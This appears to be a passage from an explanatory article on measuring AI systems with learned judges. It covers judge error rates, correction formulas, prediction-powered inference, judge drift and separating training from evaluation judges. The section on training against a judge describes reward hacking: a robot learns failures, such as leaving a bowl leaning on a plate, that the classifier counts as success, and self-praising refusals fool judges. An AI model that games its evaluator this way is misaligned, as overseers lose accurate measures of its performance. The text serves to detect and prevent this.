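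A pass also means little when the raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test pooled all the raters. When Omar and colleagues ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, only one passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

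### How errors distort a success rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how often a system succeeds, but even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading estimate. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on generated video of what their actions would lead to. A classifier judges from each video whether the robot has completed the task. The researchers tested the classifier on 500 videos from a simulator that records the true result.

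| True result | Classifier says success | Classifier says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| Failure | 24 | 200 | 224 |

The classifier labelled 468 videos (93.6%) correctly. It labelled 97.1% of the successes and 10.7% of the failures as successes. Because it mislabelled more failures than successes, its estimate of the success rate was 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%.

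That difference of 3.2 percentage points isn't a fixed property of the classifier. If p is the true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

reported rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

With the same t and f, a robot that succeeds 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 28%, since it produces more failures that the classifier can mistake for successes. One that succeeds 90% of the time would have a reported rate of 88.5%. The errors make weak systems look better and very strong ones slightly worse, so the differences between systems look smaller than they are.

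Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the weak robot this is (28.0 − 10.7) / (97.1 − 10.7), which gives back the true 20%.

The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together. For a judge that accepts 60% of successes and 50% of failures, the denominator is 0.1, so a 2-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative if the reported rate is lower than f. The values of t and f are estimates too, and with 224 failures in the test, the standard error of f is about 2 points.

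A more serious problem arises when the classifier's error rates differ on the new cases. Suppose a new robot often leaves an object just beside its target, and the classifier accepts 30% of its failures. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time, the reported success rate is 43%, and correcting it with the old error rates lowers it only to 38%. The 500 test videos came from the simulator, but the classifier is mainly used to judge generated videos, where its error rates may differ.

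Adjusting a judge for a suspected bias can also make it worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that removes a judge's preference for longer texts. The method helped when length was unrelated to quality. But in a test on summaries of 20 articles, people also rated the longer summaries higher, and the judge found only 43% of the best summaries after the adjustment, down from 52%.

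### Using a few audits to correct many verdicts

If the developer audits a random sample of the cases at hand, there is no need to assume that old error rates still apply. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, averages the judge's scores over many cases and then adds the average error from a few audited ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

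Here f(x) is the judge's score for case x, and Y is the result of the audit. The first sum covers N cases that only the judge has scored, and the second covers n audited cases. If the judge's scores are too high by 8 points on average, the audited errors average −8 points and cancel the bias. The correction works however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the audited cases are a random sample. It would fail if, for example, the developer audited only merged patches.

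When the two sets of cases are separate, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The first term is small when the judge has scored many cases. Audits alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the judge helps when its errors vary less than the results.

Suppose the robot that succeeds 20% of the time makes 10,000 attempts, and the classifier accepts 28% of them. An engineer audits 200 further attempts and finds that the classifier accepted 17 failures and missed one success. The average correction is (1 − 17)/200, or −8 points, which lowers the estimate from 28% to 20%. The standard error of this estimate is 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the 200 audits alone. Without the classifier, the engineer would need about 360 audits for the same precision.

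An estimate from the classifier alone would look much more precise. With 10,000 verdicts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 27.1% to 28.9%, and more verdicts would only narrow it around the wrong number. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) found the same problem with scores for chatbot replies. Intervals based on the uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of the experiment. After a correction that used audited cases and allowed for its own uncertainty, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value.

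### How many audits can a judge save?

A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than audits alone, because its errors may vary more than the results do. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight, which is close to zero for a judge that provides almost no information. With the best weight and a very large number of judged cases, the variance is

(1 − r²) × Var(Y)/n

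where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the audited results. One audit is then worth 1/(1 − r²) audits without the judge. In the robot classifier's table r² is 0.76, so each audit would be worth about four.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no better than the system it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of audits by more than half.

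For yes-or-no verdicts, the limit follows from the formula above. Let p be the system's success rate, which is at least 50%, and suppose the judge's accuracy is at most p. Then r² is at most 1 − 1/(2p), so each audit with the judge is worth at most 2p audits without it. If the system succeeds 80% of the time, 100 audits with the judge are worth at most 160 without it. A judge that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but would provide no information. The most useful judge with this accuracy rejects all 20 failures in every 100 attempts, along with 20 of the successes.

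The limit does not apply to the robot classifier, because it judged correctly 93.6% of the time whether the robot had succeeded, while the robot itself succeeded only 55.2% of the time. Seeing whether a bowl is on a plate is easier than putting it there. The limit matters most when a developer uses an existing language model to judge a newer one's answers to questions where recognising a right answer is about as hard as producing it.

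### When the judged system changes

A judge's test results apply to the systems whose work was in the test. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges perform when newer systems replace those. The researchers trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, both written by the same language model. The training pairs came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. The researchers then tested the judges on solutions from mostly newer models that solved 42–50%.

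Three training methods applied to three base models produced nine judges, all of which were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on those solutions, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so out-of-date training data was at least partly responsible. The newer judges also did fairly well on the older solutions, with accuracy between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the older judges'.

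The stronger group also included larger models, so the experiment doesn't separate age from ability. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the gap between them is small compared with the changes since then. The older OpenHands critic chose little better than chance among newer agents' patches, which suggests that the loss can be much larger in practice.

A developer can check for this in each new system. Landesberg proposes auditing a small random sample of the system's work and testing whether the average of Y − f is zero. If it is, the developer can keep using the judge's average scores for that system. Otherwise, the developer has to refit the scores or stop reporting them as estimates of quality. The audit addresses the main weakness of a surrogate index, which also assumes that a relationship found in old data still holds for something new.

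Landesberg tried this on 4,961 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. He first fitted the cheap judge's scores to expensive labels for one chatbot's replies. The fitted scores passed the check for three other chatbots but failed it for a fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful. Its fitted scores were 0.31 too high on average. With expensive labels for only 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of chatbots correctly 99% of the time in the largest tests, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the experiment is a better test of the statistical method than of the judge as a replacement for human raters.

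A judge can pass the check even if it is no longer reliable. If it overrates long replies and underrates short ones, the errors can average zero. Landesberg suggests also checking the average error separately for high, middling and low scores. A small number of audits can also miss a moderate shift. With 50 audits and errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is 0.04, so the check would easily detect a shift of 0.31 but could miss one of 0.05.

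### Keeping the training judge out of the final test

Training a system against a judge changes the judge's error rates even if the judge itself stays the same. Suppose a robot succeeds in 55 of 100 attempts, and the judge, a classifier, recognises all 55 successes. It also recognises 40 of the failures. In the other five, the robot leaves the bowl leaning on the edge of the plate, which the classifier mistakes for success, so it reports a success rate of 60%.

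Training against the classifier discourages the failures it detects but not the leaning bowls, which it counts as successes. After training, the robot might succeed in 80 of 100 attempts, fail detectably in five and leave the bowl leaning in 15. The classifier would then put the success rate at 95%, and the share of failures it accepts would have risen from 11% to 75%. Correcting for the old 11% rate would still give 94%, far above the true 80%. The robot would have improved, but by less than the classifier's scores indicate.

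Liu and colleagues avoid this by using their classifier to provide rewards during training but not for the final evaluation. Instead, they measure final success using the simulator's own record and, on real robots, trials with fixed criteria. The best version of training raised one robot policy's average success in the simulator from 53.3% to 90.0%. On four real tasks with 50 trials each, success rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

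A second learned judge may not be enough for the final evaluation, because judges trained on the same labels, or by one another, can share weaknesses. The self-praising refusals that wrongly earned high scores from a small judge also earned them from the larger judge that had trained it.

Separation matters even more when the judge is part of the system it scores. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding an industrial robot according to how closely its final camera image resembles those from the end of successful demonstrations. The same visual network would guide the robot's movements and compare the images, so if it missed a detail, both the movements and the scores could be wrong. The researchers plan to verify outcomes independently, keep those audits out of training, and plot them beside the robot's own scores to see whether the two diverge.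 They have no results from this training yet.

Liu and colleagues used one set of 500 attempts to choose the score at which their classifier counts an attempt as a success, and a different set to measure its errors. This separation matters because a developer who repeatedly uses the same audits to choose between judges, prompts or versions of a system will partly be selecting for luck on those cases. An unbiased final result then requires new audits of cases that played no part in those choices.
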